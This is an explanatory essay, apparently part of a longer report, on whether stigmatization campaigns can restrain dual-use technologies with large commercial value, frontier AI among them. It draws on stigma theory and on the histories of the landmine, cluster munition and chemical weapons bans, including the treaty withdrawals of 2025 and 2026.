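# Can stigmatization campaigns work against dual-use technologies with large commercial value?

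## What is stigmatization, and what makes a technology dual-use?

A stigmatization campaign is an organized effort to morally discredit a technology, some use of it, or the people who make it, usually in pursuit of a ban. The best-known campaigns target weapons. Campaigners against antipersonnel landmines helped make a standard piece of military equipment shameful to own, and most governments have since joined a treaty that bans it. Landmines have no civilian buyers, but toxic chemicals, nuclear reactors and artificial intelligence (AI) do. Officials and researchers call a technology "dual-use" if it has both civilian and military uses or, more loosely, both good and bad ones. People disagree about whether stigma can restrain a technology that is dangerous in some hands but useful or profitable in most others. They disagree most sharply about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose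 AI models of their time.

### Stigma in people, companies and states

The Greeks cut or burned signs into the bodies of slaves, criminals and traitors so that others would know to avoid them. The sociologist Erving Goffman, in his 1963 book *Stigma*, on which most later work draws, kept the idea of avoidance but dropped the need for a physical mark. He defines a stigma as an attribute that is "deeply discrediting", but adds that the discredit lies in the relationship between the attribute and what people expect of the person who has it. A professional criminal he quotes used to check whether anyone he knew was watching before he entered a public library, which a middle-class boy would enter without a thought. By the same reasoning, a device becomes shameful among people who hold certain expectations of its owners, not because of its physics or chemistry.

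Goffman writes that a stigma turns others away from a person, "breaking the claim that his other attributes have on us". Onlookers no longer count the person's kindness or cleverness. Similarly, a stigma against a technology would lead people to disregard its benefits. Campaigners against landmines had few benefits to overcome, whereas campaigners against a medicine or a search engine would face a great many.

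Management scholars later applied the idea to organizations. *A General Theory of Organizational Stigma*, by Devers, Dewett and colleagues, defines an organizational stigma as a label that leads a particular group of stakeholders to see in an organization a deep-seated flaw that "deindividuates and discredits" it. Deindividuation distinguishes stigma from a bad reputation. A bad reputation concerns the quality of one firm's work, but people who stigmatize a firm stop seeing it as an individual firm and see it as an example of a bad category.

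On this account, the process starts when someone judges that an organization has broken a deeply held norm. This judgement is more likely the more serious the act was and the more easily the organization could have avoided it. The accuser concludes that the organization's values are opposed to their own, and starts to label and vilify it. The label becomes a stigma only when a critical mass of the accuser's group accepts it, which is more likely if the members already think alike and the accuser has high standing among them. Members then deal with the organization less, or on harsher terms, partly because they fear being discredited too. In the 1990s, more than half of the charities to which the tobacco company Philip Morris offered grants refused them.

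Devers and colleagues propose this as a theory and illustrate it, but they don't test it. Two of their illustrations give campaigners reason for caution. Activists called the retailer Wal-Mart evil over its treatment of workers while many customers and financial analysts still admired it, so one audience can strongly stigmatize an organization that another does not. Organizations can also escape stigma by cutting off the offending part, as several financial firms did when they closed their subprime lending units. This is harder when the stigma covers a whole industry. Piazza (2016), in *Firm Behavior and the Emergence of Activism in Stigmatized Industries*, treats arms and tobacco producers as cases of categorical stigma, which is disapproval of every organization in a category simply because it belongs there. A firm may be able to leave the category if it has other lines of business, but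 otherwise it would have to close.

*Stigma Management in International Relations* (Adler-Nissen 2014) describes four components of stigmatization among states: others label a state, link the label to a stereotype, separate "them" from "us", and lower the state's standing and treat it worse. For example, an index that ranks countries by perceived corruption labels all of them, but full stigma requires that some lose status as a result. Adler-Nissen calls the states that try to impose the stigma the "audience of normals", and stresses that they may fail. Postwar West Germany accepted its stigma and worked to regain respectability, Austria denied that it was any different from its accusers, and Cuba took pride in the condemnation. She chose these countries because they fit her three types, so they cannot show how often each response occurs. Her argument suggests that we should expect defiance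 when the accused state does not share the norm or is powerful enough to ignore the shaming. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to shame the states that lead in an advanced technology, since they tend to be powerful.

Weapons can be stigmatized too. Price (1995), in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, asked why chemical weapons, among countless innovations in weaponry, "carry the stigma of moral illegitimacy". He looked for the answer in history and found a good deal of accident there, whereas many theorists of international politics would expect states to renounce only weapons that are useless to them. At a US Senate hearing in 1990, for instance, someone remarked that gas must be reprehensible since even Hitler had refrained from using it in battle, but nobody present knew why he had refrained.

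Price's word "taboo" is stronger than "stigma". A taboo is a prohibition so widely internalized that people barely consider breaking it, whatever the advantage. In 2013 someone in Syria broke the prohibition on gas, in the first large-scale chemical attack for twenty-five years, and both sides denied having done it. Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, took the denials and the public outcry as signs that the attack was reinforcing the norm. The denials are weaker evidence than the outcry, because a government may deny an atrocity out of fear of retaliation rather than shame. They are still some evidence, since armies do not usually deny using conventional weapons such as artillery.

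### How stigma differs from bans, regulation and boycotts

A ban is a rule, and people can obey or break it without feeling disgraced. Regulation need not involve condemnation. Under the European Union's export scheme, which EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls* summarizes, a firm that wants to sell listed lasers, computers or navigation equipment abroad must apply for an authorization, name the buyer and the end use, and keep records for five years. Nobody thinks less of the firm for applying. A boycott is a concerted refusal to deal with someone, often until they meet a demand. Stigma has no such end, and Adler-Nissen notes that an identity can stay "spoiled" after the behaviour has changed.

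Stigma and law can reinforce each other. Stigma can help bring about a law, as it did with landmines, and a law can strengthen stigma. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* quotes a 1997 book in which Price argues that moral condemnation of gas came to centre on the treaty articles against it, until it became unacceptable to reopen the old debate about whether gas was less humane than other weapons. Condemnation can also shape ordinary regulation. The EU scheme, for example, requires a licence for surveillance technology that buyers are likely to use for internal repression.

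A boycott may result from stigma, as when charities refused tobacco money, or may be an attempt to create it. At a quantum technology conference in Amsterdam in May 2025, researchers protested against a company that was helping to build a quantum computer for the Israeli military, and called for a boycott of the whole event because the company had a booth there. *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* (Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens, 2026) reports the episode and describes the protest as small. It is a reasonable example of early stigmatization, with a label and some accusers but no critical mass.

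### What stigma attaches to, and who has to feel it

Campaigners have to decide whether to stigmatize an object, a use, a maker or an aim that nobody has yet achieved. Landmines are stigmatized as objects, so mere possession is the offence. In Syria the stigma attached to a use, so the parties denied using chemical weapons, while chemical manufacturers elsewhere had no reason to feel ashamed of their products. Campaigns against tobacco companies target the maker, as does the online post *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working* in the AI industry. An early example of an unachieved aim is the asphyxiating shell, which Price notes was debated at the Hague peace conference of 1899 before anyone had developed one. The nearest present-day counterpart is superintelligence, AI that would far outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

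The choice of what to stigmatize matters more for a useful technology than for a weapon. If the object itself becomes shameful, people lose its benefits too. Stigma on a use leaves the product on sale, but someone must then establish who used it and for what. Stigma on a maker can leave competitors untouched and may barely affect a diversified company. Few people lose anything when campaigners condemn an aim, because it has no customers yet. But it has no victims yet either, so campaigners must ask the public to be revolted by a predicted harm.

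Stigmatization campaigns also need an audience that can withhold something. Governments can refuse permission or contracts, investors can withhold capital, and customers can stop buying. Workers matter most where their skills are scarce, which is one reason to take the quantum researchers' protest seriously despite its size. Voters mostly act through governments. If Devers and colleagues are right that labels spread best among people who think alike, a single profession should be easier to win over than an electorate. But a label that spreads only within a profession may not affect sales, as Wal-Mart's critics discovered.

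### Two senses of "dual-use"

In the narrower sense, a dual-use technology is one with both civilian and military uses. The term has this meaning in the EU's export rules and usually in arms control. The earliest use Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens could find is from 1993, in a passage about weapons of mass destruction where the concept was evidently taken for granted.

The wider sense, which owes much to biology, contrasts beneficial uses with harmful ones, whoever the user is. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* traces a change of emphasis to a 2004 American policy report, which identified research itself, as well as equipment and materials, as a source of danger. *Defusing the legal and ethical minefield of epigenetic applications in the military* reproduces the US National Academies' definition, which covers life-science research whose results someone, not necessarily an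 army, could directly misapply to threaten public health, crops, the environment or national security.

The two senses often overlap, but not always. A scanner used to check soldiers for brain damage after explosions is military and harms no one. Ammonium nitrate, an example in *Ethical prompting*, has obvious civilian uses and great destructive potential, which a private bomber can exploit as well as a soldier can. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens conclude that "dual-use" describes a technology without judging it, and that any judgement depends on the users, the purpose and the context. This seems right, so campaigners gain little by proving that a technology is dual-use, because they still have to say which part of it is wrong.

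*Dual-Use and Trustworthy* reports that the wider sense is now more common for AI, after a recent shift from contrasting civilian and military purposes to contrasting "beneficial" and "harmful" ones. Governments differ in how they use the term. Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 policy brief, found that the US executive order on AI then in force labelled general-purpose models dual-use because they might help with biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities, deceive the public or replicate themselves. The EU's AI Act did not use the term for AI models. Self-replication is neither a civilian nor a military purpose, since the worry is what the system might do without a human misusing it.

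### Why commercial value is a separate matter

Dual use and commercial value vary independently, though they are easy to confuse because many famous dual-use technologies are also big business. Classifying five technologies roughly by both properties shows the difference.

| Technology | Dual-use? | Commercial value |
|---|---|---|
| Landmines | No. A single-purpose weapon | Low. Only armed forces and armed groups want them |
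| Toxic chemicals | Yes, in both senses | High. Many industries depend on them |
| Nuclear fission | Yes. Reactors and bombs | Substantial, but concentrated in utilities and their suppliers |
| Genetically modified crops | Hardly, although biotechnology as a whole is | High for seed companies and many growers |
| Frontier AI | Yes, in both senses | High, and spread across much of the economy |

Genetically modified crops can attract condemnation and earn a great deal of money without being dual-use in any significant way, because their opponents mostly object to their intended use on farms and in food. Some research on dangerous pathogens, by contrast, is thoroughly dual-use but yields almost nothing to sell.

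The two properties also obstruct a campaign in different ways. Dual use makes the target hard to define, because the same item is harmless in one place and dangerous in another. Commercial value means that some people would lose from a ban and will fight it. Their number and distribution both matter. A handful of electric utilities can abandon a reactor and generate power some other way, at a cost. It is harder to say who would be unaffected if a general-purpose technology disappeared from offices, laboratories and telephones.

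### The dispute in brief

Sceptics hold that stigma needs a clear villain and few people who would lose out, and that AI has neither. A campaign would have to disgust people who find AI products useful, and the gravest harms that critics fear have not happened. *Likelihood of an anti-AI backlash*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges a related argument, that companies and rival states have "irresistible" incentives to develop AI quickly. One commenter on *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI development*, a 2023 essay by Geoffrey Miller, predicted that any public outrage would come from misuse of limited, everyday AI, although most of the danger lay in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The commenter doubted that such outrage would be well aimed or globally coordinated.

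The reply is that condemnation has restrained profitable practices before, despite similar incentives. Miller expects a non-violent movement, using social and economic pressure as well as politics, to slow AGI even if formal regulation does not. *Are there other technologies besides AGI whose development has been slowed*, part of the discussion of that essay, names nuclear power and certain kinds of genetic engineering as precedents. Both were commercial technologies with powerful backers, so they are better precedents than landmines. But they don't establish that stigma slowed development until someone separates its effect from those of cost, accidents and ordinary regulation.

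The sceptics' case is strongest against a campaign to stigmatize AI as a whole, which few of their opponents need to defend. Those opponents need only show that frontier AI contains a narrower target, whether a use, a maker or an aim, that involves an identifiable wrongdoer and that not too many people would miss.

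## How did campaigns make landmines and cluster munitions unacceptable?

Until the early 1990s, most armies stocked antipersonnel mines, small explosive charges that go off when someone steps on or disturbs them, and few people thought worse of the armies for it. By the end of 1997, 122 governments had signed a treaty renouncing these mines. Eleven years later, campaigners won a similar treaty against cluster munitions, which are bombs, shells and rockets that open in the air and scatter dozens or hundreds of small bomblets. Both weapons were narrow targets, of the kind a campaign against AI would have to find. Even so, making them shameful took a good deal of work, and since 2025 several governments have gone back on their renunciation.

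### The case against landmines

The early evidence came from surgeons. In 1991 Robin Coupland, a surgeon with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and a colleague published an account in the *British Medical Journal* of 757 mine patients treated at ICRC hospitals for the war-wounded. People who survived stepping on a buried mine typically lost a foot or a leg, and the patients included civilians. Mines had mostly been a subject for military engineers, but hospital records allowed doctors and aid workers to count the injured and treat mines as the cause of an epidemic.

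Six charities and human rights groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Newspapers printed photographs of amputees, many of them children, and in January 1997 Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through a partly cleared minefield in Angola in front of the international press. The Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, the 1997 Peace Prize. The committee thought that more than a hundred million mines were probably in the ground, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Deminers later came to regard such totals as much too high, though the hospital evidence did not depend on them.

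Injuries alone would not have singled out mines, because artillery also maims people. In his 1998 article *Reversing the Gun Sights*, Price argued that campaigners solved this problem by "grafting", or attaching a new norm to one that people already hold. They grafted the case against mines onto two old rules of war, that soldiers must distinguish combatants from civilians and must not cause needless suffering. A mine explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it, and it remains active after the war ends. Campaigners also called mines weapons of mass destruction in slow motion, comparing them with weapons already in disgrace.

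The treaty that followed shows some of this grafting. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use antipersonnel mines. A speaker at the launch of *Landmine Monitor 2025*, the campaign's annual report, traced the phrase "under any circumstances" directly to the Chemical Weapons Convention (UNOG Newsroom, *UNIDIR Press conference*, 2025). Price thinks campaigners can graft only if they have an older norm to work with, which depends partly on historical luck, and if the comparison persuades people.

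Campaigners also reversed the burden of proof. Governments usually treat a weapon as legitimate until someone shows that it is not, but the campaign asked armies to show that they needed mines, a tactic that Price likens to Socratic questioning. *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, a 1996 study of 26 past conflicts that the ICRC commissioned, concluded that the mines' limited military value did not come close to justifying their human cost. That same year, fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War, told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible. The ICRC already favoured a ban, and serving American commanders disagreed with the retired ones, but politicians who wanted to give up mines could now cite soldiers who agreed with them.

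### The Ottawa Process

Governments had been discussing mines under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions required every state's agreement. Those talks produced a ban on blinding lasers in 1995 but only modest new limits on mines, because the states that used mines most would not accept more. Meanwhile, the campaign published a "good list" of governments that supported an immediate ban, along with a bad list. A government could join the good list by making a public statement, and would look foolish if it later backed out.

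Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted a conference in Ottawa in October 1996 for governments that said they wanted a ban. Fifty attended as full participants and 24 as observers. At the close, Axworthy invited them all to return within fourteen months to sign a finished treaty, an invitation few of the diplomats present had expected. This alternative to the consensus talks became known as the Ottawa Process. Global Rift, drawing on Canada's Library of Parliament, attributes the process's success to cooperation with civil society groups, a coalition of small and middle powers, and the change of forum.

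In September 1997, Norway hosted the final treaty negotiations in Oslo under rules that allowed a vote. The United States asked for exceptions for Korea and for systems that scatter antipersonnel mines together with anti-tank mines. It could have held out for these in a consensus forum, but in Oslo it lacked the votes, and it stayed out of the treaty. In Ottawa, 122 governments signed the treaty on 3 and 4 December 1997, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten, and they cannot opt out of any part of the treaty.

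Campaigners therefore got a simple rule, but without the United States, Russia and China. That trade-off may have been worthwhile for building a stigma, because people can condemn a government for owning a forbidden object without the expertise they would need to condemn it for using the wrong fuse in the wrong place.

### Cluster munitions as "de facto landmines"

Cluster munitions were harder to stigmatize than landmines. A mine is designed to lie in place until a victim sets it off, but a cluster bomblet is designed to explode on landing and acts like a mine only when it fails. Armies also valued cluster munitions more, since one shell can strike troops or vehicles across a wide area. Human rights groups and aid organizations formed the Cluster Munition Coalition in 2003 and described unexploded bomblets as "de facto landmines". This was grafting again, this time onto the stigma that landmines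 had by then acquired.

The campaign against cluster munitions gained most of its force from Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah. In the last days of the war, Israel fired huge numbers of cluster munitions into southern Lebanon, where people returning home found bomblets in their gardens and fields. The UN's humanitarian chief, Jan Egeland, called this immoral. Governments that wanted to keep the weapons replied that better fuses would solve the problem, and asked for exemptions. Campaigners challenged them to prove that any particular model was accurate and reliable enough to spare civilians (Human Rights Watch, 2025). In Lebanon, the aid organization Norwegian People's Aid had found that around 10% of the bomblets failed to explode on impact, and that 25% of those with a self-destruct device did not work as intended. Laboratory tests had suggested far better results, so the manufacturers'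 assurances became much less credible.

The diplomacy followed the earlier pattern. In November 2006, the consensus talks failed to agree to negotiate a ban. Norway invited willing governments to Oslo three months later, which began the Oslo Process. Negotiators adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on 30 May 2008. It forbids the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of the weapons. It entered into force on 1 August 2010 (Humanity & Inclusion, *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban*, 2026).

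The negotiators left one gap in their definition, which excludes weapons with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms, seeks out a single target, and can both destroy and deactivate itself. Because they defined the banned weapons by the features that endanger civilians, a few advanced weapons remained permitted.

If campaigners condemn a weapon because it malfunctions, governments can respond by promising to make it more reliable, as the United States did with cluster munitions. In 2008 it announced that from 2019 it would stop using cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1%, but in 2017 it postponed that limit indefinitely. Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026) notes that the United States has continued to buy and sell types that it claims have a lower failure rate.

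### Were these weapons simply not worth keeping?

Sceptics argue that in both treaties governments gave up weapons that were cheap, crude and close to obsolete, and that the moral language mattered little. The commercial part of this explanation is hard to dispute. The following figures come from Amnesty International USA, Global Rift and Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the cluster munition campaign's annual report.

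| | Antipersonnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | More than 50 countries in the past, of which 41 had stopped by about 2020 | 18 countries still make them or reserve the right to |
| Exports | The United States stopped in 1992 | At least 15 countries supplied at least 60 others in the past |
| Stocks destroyed | More than 55 million mines, by 94 countries | 1.49 million munitions with 179 million bomblets, by 42 countries |
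| Treaty members in late 2026 | 162 | 112, and 12 more have signed |

In the 1990s people commonly put the price of a mine at $3 to $30. At those prices, the 55 million mines that governments have since destroyed cost $165 million to $1.65 billion, spread over dozens of countries and several decades. This is only a rough guide to the market, but it helps explain why no large industry fought the ban. The manufacturers were state factories or arms companies with other products. Cluster munitions are worth more. One Pentagon order for Israeli-made cluster shells, reported in February 2026, is worth at least $210 million. But only armed forces buy them, and some investors have sold their shares in the manufacturers without much hardship. Neither campaign had to overcome a large commercial interest, so neither is evidence that stigma can do so.

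The military half of the explanation, that armed forces no longer had much use for these weapons, is weaker. When the Obama administration restricted mines in 2014, the office of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff still called them "a valuable tool", as Just Security reports. The Trump White House cancelled those limits in 2020, saying they could put American troops at a "severe disadvantage". In May 2008 the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, agreed to scrap both of Britain's remaining types of cluster munition, although the Ministry of Defence had wanted to keep them.

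Still, it is difficult to separate the campaign's effect from that of the Cold War's end. European governments no longer expected to defend a long land border against tanks and infantry, so mines were becoming less useful to them while the stigma grew. A campaign that succeeds when a weapon's value is low may fail when that value rises again, and until recently there was no good opportunity to test this.

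### Did governments outside the treaties change?

Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any treaty member since 2008. This is weaker evidence of the stigma's effect than it seems, because the governments that joined were mostly those least interested in using the weapon. The conduct of governments that refused to join is a better test of whether the stigma itself changes behavior.

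In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), a study of the mine ban and the International Criminal Court, Adam Bower argues that once most governments treat a practice as illegitimate, even a powerful state outside the treaty has to explain itself for continuing it, and may find it easier to conform without signing. He finds that the United States came to observe much of the mine ban treaty despite refusing to join it.

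The American record fits this, though the dates complicate it. Amnesty International USA reports no use of antipersonnel mines since 1991, apart from a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002, no exports since 1992 and no production since 1997. The last large-scale use came a year before the campaign began, so stigma cannot have caused the pause in use, although it may have prolonged it. The United States also fought most of its later wars with control of the air and little need for defensive minefields. The end of exports and production is better evidence for Bower, because Congress halted exports as the campaign began and production ended in the year of the treaty.

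American officials never settled on a position either. The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* counts seven separate landmine policies since 1996. Obama promised in 2014 to use antipersonnel mines only in Korea, Trump lifted the restriction in 2020, and Biden restored it in 2022. Biden then sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024 under what his administration called a "limited exception". Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions States Should Uphold Ban Treaty* (2025) counts at least seven American transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, although American forces had not used them since 2009.

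Bower could reply that an official who makes an exception concedes that there is a rule. This has some merit, but the argument becomes hard to refute if obedience and excused disobedience both count as evidence for it. In March 2026, for example, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, condemned Iran's cluster munition attacks on Israel and called the weapon "inherently indiscriminate", while his own government kept a stockpile and was buying more. He evidently expected the accusation to hurt Iran, so the stigma was strong enough to use against an enemy, but it had not persuaded the Pentagon to give up its own cluster munitions.

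Governments at war have shown less restraint. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, all outside the cluster munitions treaty, used these weapons between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Amnesty International USA named only three governments whose forces had used mines in the five years before 2020: Syria, Myanmar and North Korea. *Landmine Monitor 2026*, published in November, found new use by Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports the Monitor's count of 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and unexploded ordnance in 2025, about 84% of them civilians. About half were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty, although many of the Syrian victims were returning home to land mined earlier.

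### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

The stigma went untested until Russia's invasion of Ukraine made mines and cluster munitions valuable again to governments that had renounced them. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty first, and according to the ICRC, no state had previously withdrawn from a global humanitarian treaty. Five governments then left the Mine Ban Treaty (the Ottawa agreement). Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) lists the dates they gave notice, and each withdrawal took effect six months later.

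| Country | Treaty | Notice | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Mine ban | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Mine ban | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Mine ban | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Ukraine could not follow the five countries that withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty, because the treaty does not let a country leave while it is fighting a war. In July 2025 it announced instead that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty. The other members rejected this at their meeting in Geneva that December, because the treaty does not provide for suspension. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson 2026) reports that some delegations at the meeting acknowledged the departing states' security concerns, while others denied that mines had any military use that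 could outweigh the harm. The final report expressed "regret" at the withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too mild. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines again.

American policy shifted in the same month. The US Department of War's *Review of the Department of War's Policy on Landmines* (2025), a memorandum from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new landmine policy on 2 December 2025. Hegseth called mines a "force multiplier", removed all geographic limits on their use, and let regional commanders authorize it. But he kept the ban on "persistent" mines, those that cannot destroy and deactivate themselves, and required every activated mine to be built to self-destruct within 30 days. The United States had already accepted some such rules by treaty, though Hegseth's go further in some respects.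 He evidently still thought it necessary to distinguish American mines from those that maim farmers decades after being laid.

In March 2026, photographs from southern Iran showed what munitions experts identified as American anti-tank mines in a residential area. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that this was apparently the first American use of landmines in more than two decades. The Mine Ban Treaty does not cover anti-tank mines, but the Gator system that scatters them can also carry antipersonnel mines. American negotiators had tried to exempt such mixed systems from the treaty in 1997. Human Rights Watch asked in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) whether antipersonnel mines had fallen there too, but nobody has established whether they did.

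US support for the cluster munitions treaty has also weakened. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the UN General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the treaty. Only Russia also voted against the resolution, while 138 states voted for it, including 25 outside the treaty. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey. Handicap International notes that a Bulgarian company would take part in the delivery, although Bulgaria is a party to the treaty.

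### How deep was the stigma?

These events could mean that the stigma was always shallow, and that governments condemned mines while they had no use for them and stopped when an enemy appeared. Campaigners answer that nearly all members have stayed. Five of the mine treaty's 166 members withdrew, and Lebanon has since joined, bringing the total to 162. At least 47 countries condemned Lithuania's departure from the cluster munitions treaty, and no other country has followed it.

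Most of the members that stayed have no hostile army on their borders and lose little by keeping their word, so we can't learn much from their number alone. But Norway also borders Russia, though only in the far north, and it has remained in both treaties, so fear of Russia does not lead every government to the same decision. Norway also had more of its reputation at stake than Estonia or Poland did, because it had hosted the negotiations for one treaty and started the process that led to the other.

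The governments that left the treaty seem to have expected criticism and wanted to limit it. They followed the legal procedure, waited out the six months, and blamed Russia for forcing the decision on them. Ukraine similarly looked for a way to set its obligations aside without renouncing the treaty. But mines were not taboo in Price's strong sense for the governments that left, since their ministers had openly recommended withdrawal for months beforehand. These governments also have not clearly lost standing among their allies, and Adler-Nissen counts such a loss as part of full stigmatization.

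The sceptics therefore seem to be right about the countries nearest to Russia, where the stigma delayed rearmament and made it more awkward but could not prevent it. Elsewhere, the campaigns achieved more than the weapons' low value alone would explain. Governments destroyed tens of millions of mines that would have cost almost nothing to keep, and most producers stopped making them. The withdrawals are still a bad sign for anyone who wants to stigmatize a more useful technology, because fear of a neighbour was enough to bring mines back even though almost nobody had made money from them.

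## How were chemical weapons and blinding lasers banned without banning chemicals and lasers?

Governments agreed to ban chemical weapons in 1993 and blinding lasers in 1995. Both are purpose-based bans, which forbid using a technology for certain ends but leave its other uses lawful. Campaigners could ask governments to destroy every antipersonnel mine because mines had no use outside war, but they could not ask the same for chlorine or lasers. The German army released chlorine on Allied trenches in 1915, but waterworks also use it to disinfect drinking water. Surgeons, surveyors and gunners all use lasers. The chemical ban is the more informative of the two because a very large industry had to comply with it and several governments have since broken it.

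### How gas became shameful

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, governments promised not to use shells that spread asphyxiating gas. Price and Tannenwald report in *Norms and Deterrence* that most delegates accepted the ban because they did not expect it to matter. The ban applied only in wars between signatories, and it lapsed if a non-signatory joined in. The American delegation rejected it, and one member remarked on a tendency to "attach odium" to their position. Refusing the ban therefore carried some stigma years before anyone had the weapon. The same conference outlawed poison with no real discussion, since jurists had condemned it for centuries, and this gave later opponents of gas an old norm to build on.

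In 1915 the Germans released chlorine from cylinders instead of firing it in shells, and argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with artillery. Other armies soon used gas too. By the usual estimates, gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, roughly 1% of military deaths.

Chemical companies then helped to make the public afraid of gas, though they did not intend to help ban it. In the United States and Britain, the companies wanted tariffs on foreign chemicals and the armies' gas warfare departments wanted to avoid closure, so both warned the public of catastrophic gas attacks. Opponents of gas described the same catastrophes for their own reasons, so hardly anyone corrected the exaggerations. Price and Tannenwald think that without this scare, a ban might not have reached the international agenda.

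At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised governments to treat gas like any other weapon. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, ignored their advice and won agreement to a treaty with a complete ban on the first use of gas. The treaty never came into force, but diplomats reused its clause on gas as the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925. At each step, the delegates believed they were only restating an earlier rule, which made it easy to agree.

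The Geneva Protocol bans using gas in war, but not making or storing it. Most governments also reserved the right to stop observing the protocol towards anyone who broke it, so in practice they had only promised not to use gas first, as *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* points out. The United States signed the protocol but did not ratify it until 1975. In the Senate debate, David Reed objected that a ban would force Americans to bayonet and shell their enemies "instead of blinding them for an hour or so".

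### Why gas and not artillery?

In his 2013 essay on Syria, Price wrote that death from gas is not necessarily more horrible than death from anything else. He attributes the stigma to a series of half-serious promises, the interwar fear of gas attacks on cities, and the idea that "civilized" nations did not use gas on one another.

There are three common rival explanations. One is that armies gave up gas because it was useless, but Price and Tannenwald reply that military planners often rated it highly. Another is that people instinctively recoil from gas, but in the 1920s the argument that it was humane had respectable supporters. The third is that each side feared retaliation in kind. That fear certainly mattered in Europe during the Second World War, as did armies' poor preparation for gas warfare. But the United States also refrained from using gas against Japanese troops dug into caves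 on Pacific islands, where, in Price and Tannenwald's judgement, it would have worked very well and Japan posed no threat of retaliation. President Roosevelt's personal opposition to gas might explain this restraint, but the restraint continued after he died in April 1945, even though American public opinion was by then less hostile to using gas on the Japanese.

The appeal to civilization protected only some people. Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935–36 and said Ethiopia was unworthy of the rank of a civilized nation. Japan used gas in China and by January 2026 had declared 174,417 items of chemical weaponry it had abandoned there. When Iraq used gas against Iran and its own Kurds in the 1980s, other governments reacted weakly. Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told critics in 1988 that they were "living on a civilized continent".

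Even so, Iraq behaved differently from Germany in 1915. It denied using gas until the last year of the war, then pleaded self-defence while endorsing the general rule. Nobody revived Senator Reed's argument that gas was merciful. Price treats the absence of that argument as the best sign that the stigma had deepened, and it is better evidence than the rarity of gas attacks, which could have other causes. His account of accidents explains how the ban got into law better than why it lasted. He argues that it lasted because decades without gas warfare became a reason in themselves to continue without it. In an interview for BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, he adds that the public never got used to pictures of civilians choking on gas.

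### How the convention separates weapons from chemicals

The muted response to Iraq embarrassed many governments, and they finished negotiating a much stronger treaty soon afterwards. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. Its 193 members may not develop, make, store, transfer or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that they comply.

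Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which OPCW reproduces, defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose. A list of forbidden chemicals would have caught useful substances and missed any poison that chemists invented later. Under the treaty's general purpose criterion, all toxic chemicals and their ingredients count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exemption applies only if the types and quantities fit those purposes. The permitted purposes are industrial, agricultural, medical, pharmaceutical and research work, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement. Munitions designed to release toxic chemicals also count as chemical weapons, even when empty.

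A city waterworks, for example, may keep tonnes of chlorine because disinfection is a peaceful purpose and requires that much. An army base may keep some to treat its own water. But if the base has hundreds of cylinders and hardly any water to treat, inspectors would be right to suspect a weapon, because the quantity doesn't fit the stated purpose. If someone drops a cylinder on people to poison them, the chlorine is a chemical weapon, even if the cylinder is identical to those at the waterworks.

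OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that its investigators found that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one yellow pressurized cylinder onto a cave system at Kafr Zeita, Syria, on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people. An earlier OPCW mission had identified the cylinder as an industrial chlorine cylinder.

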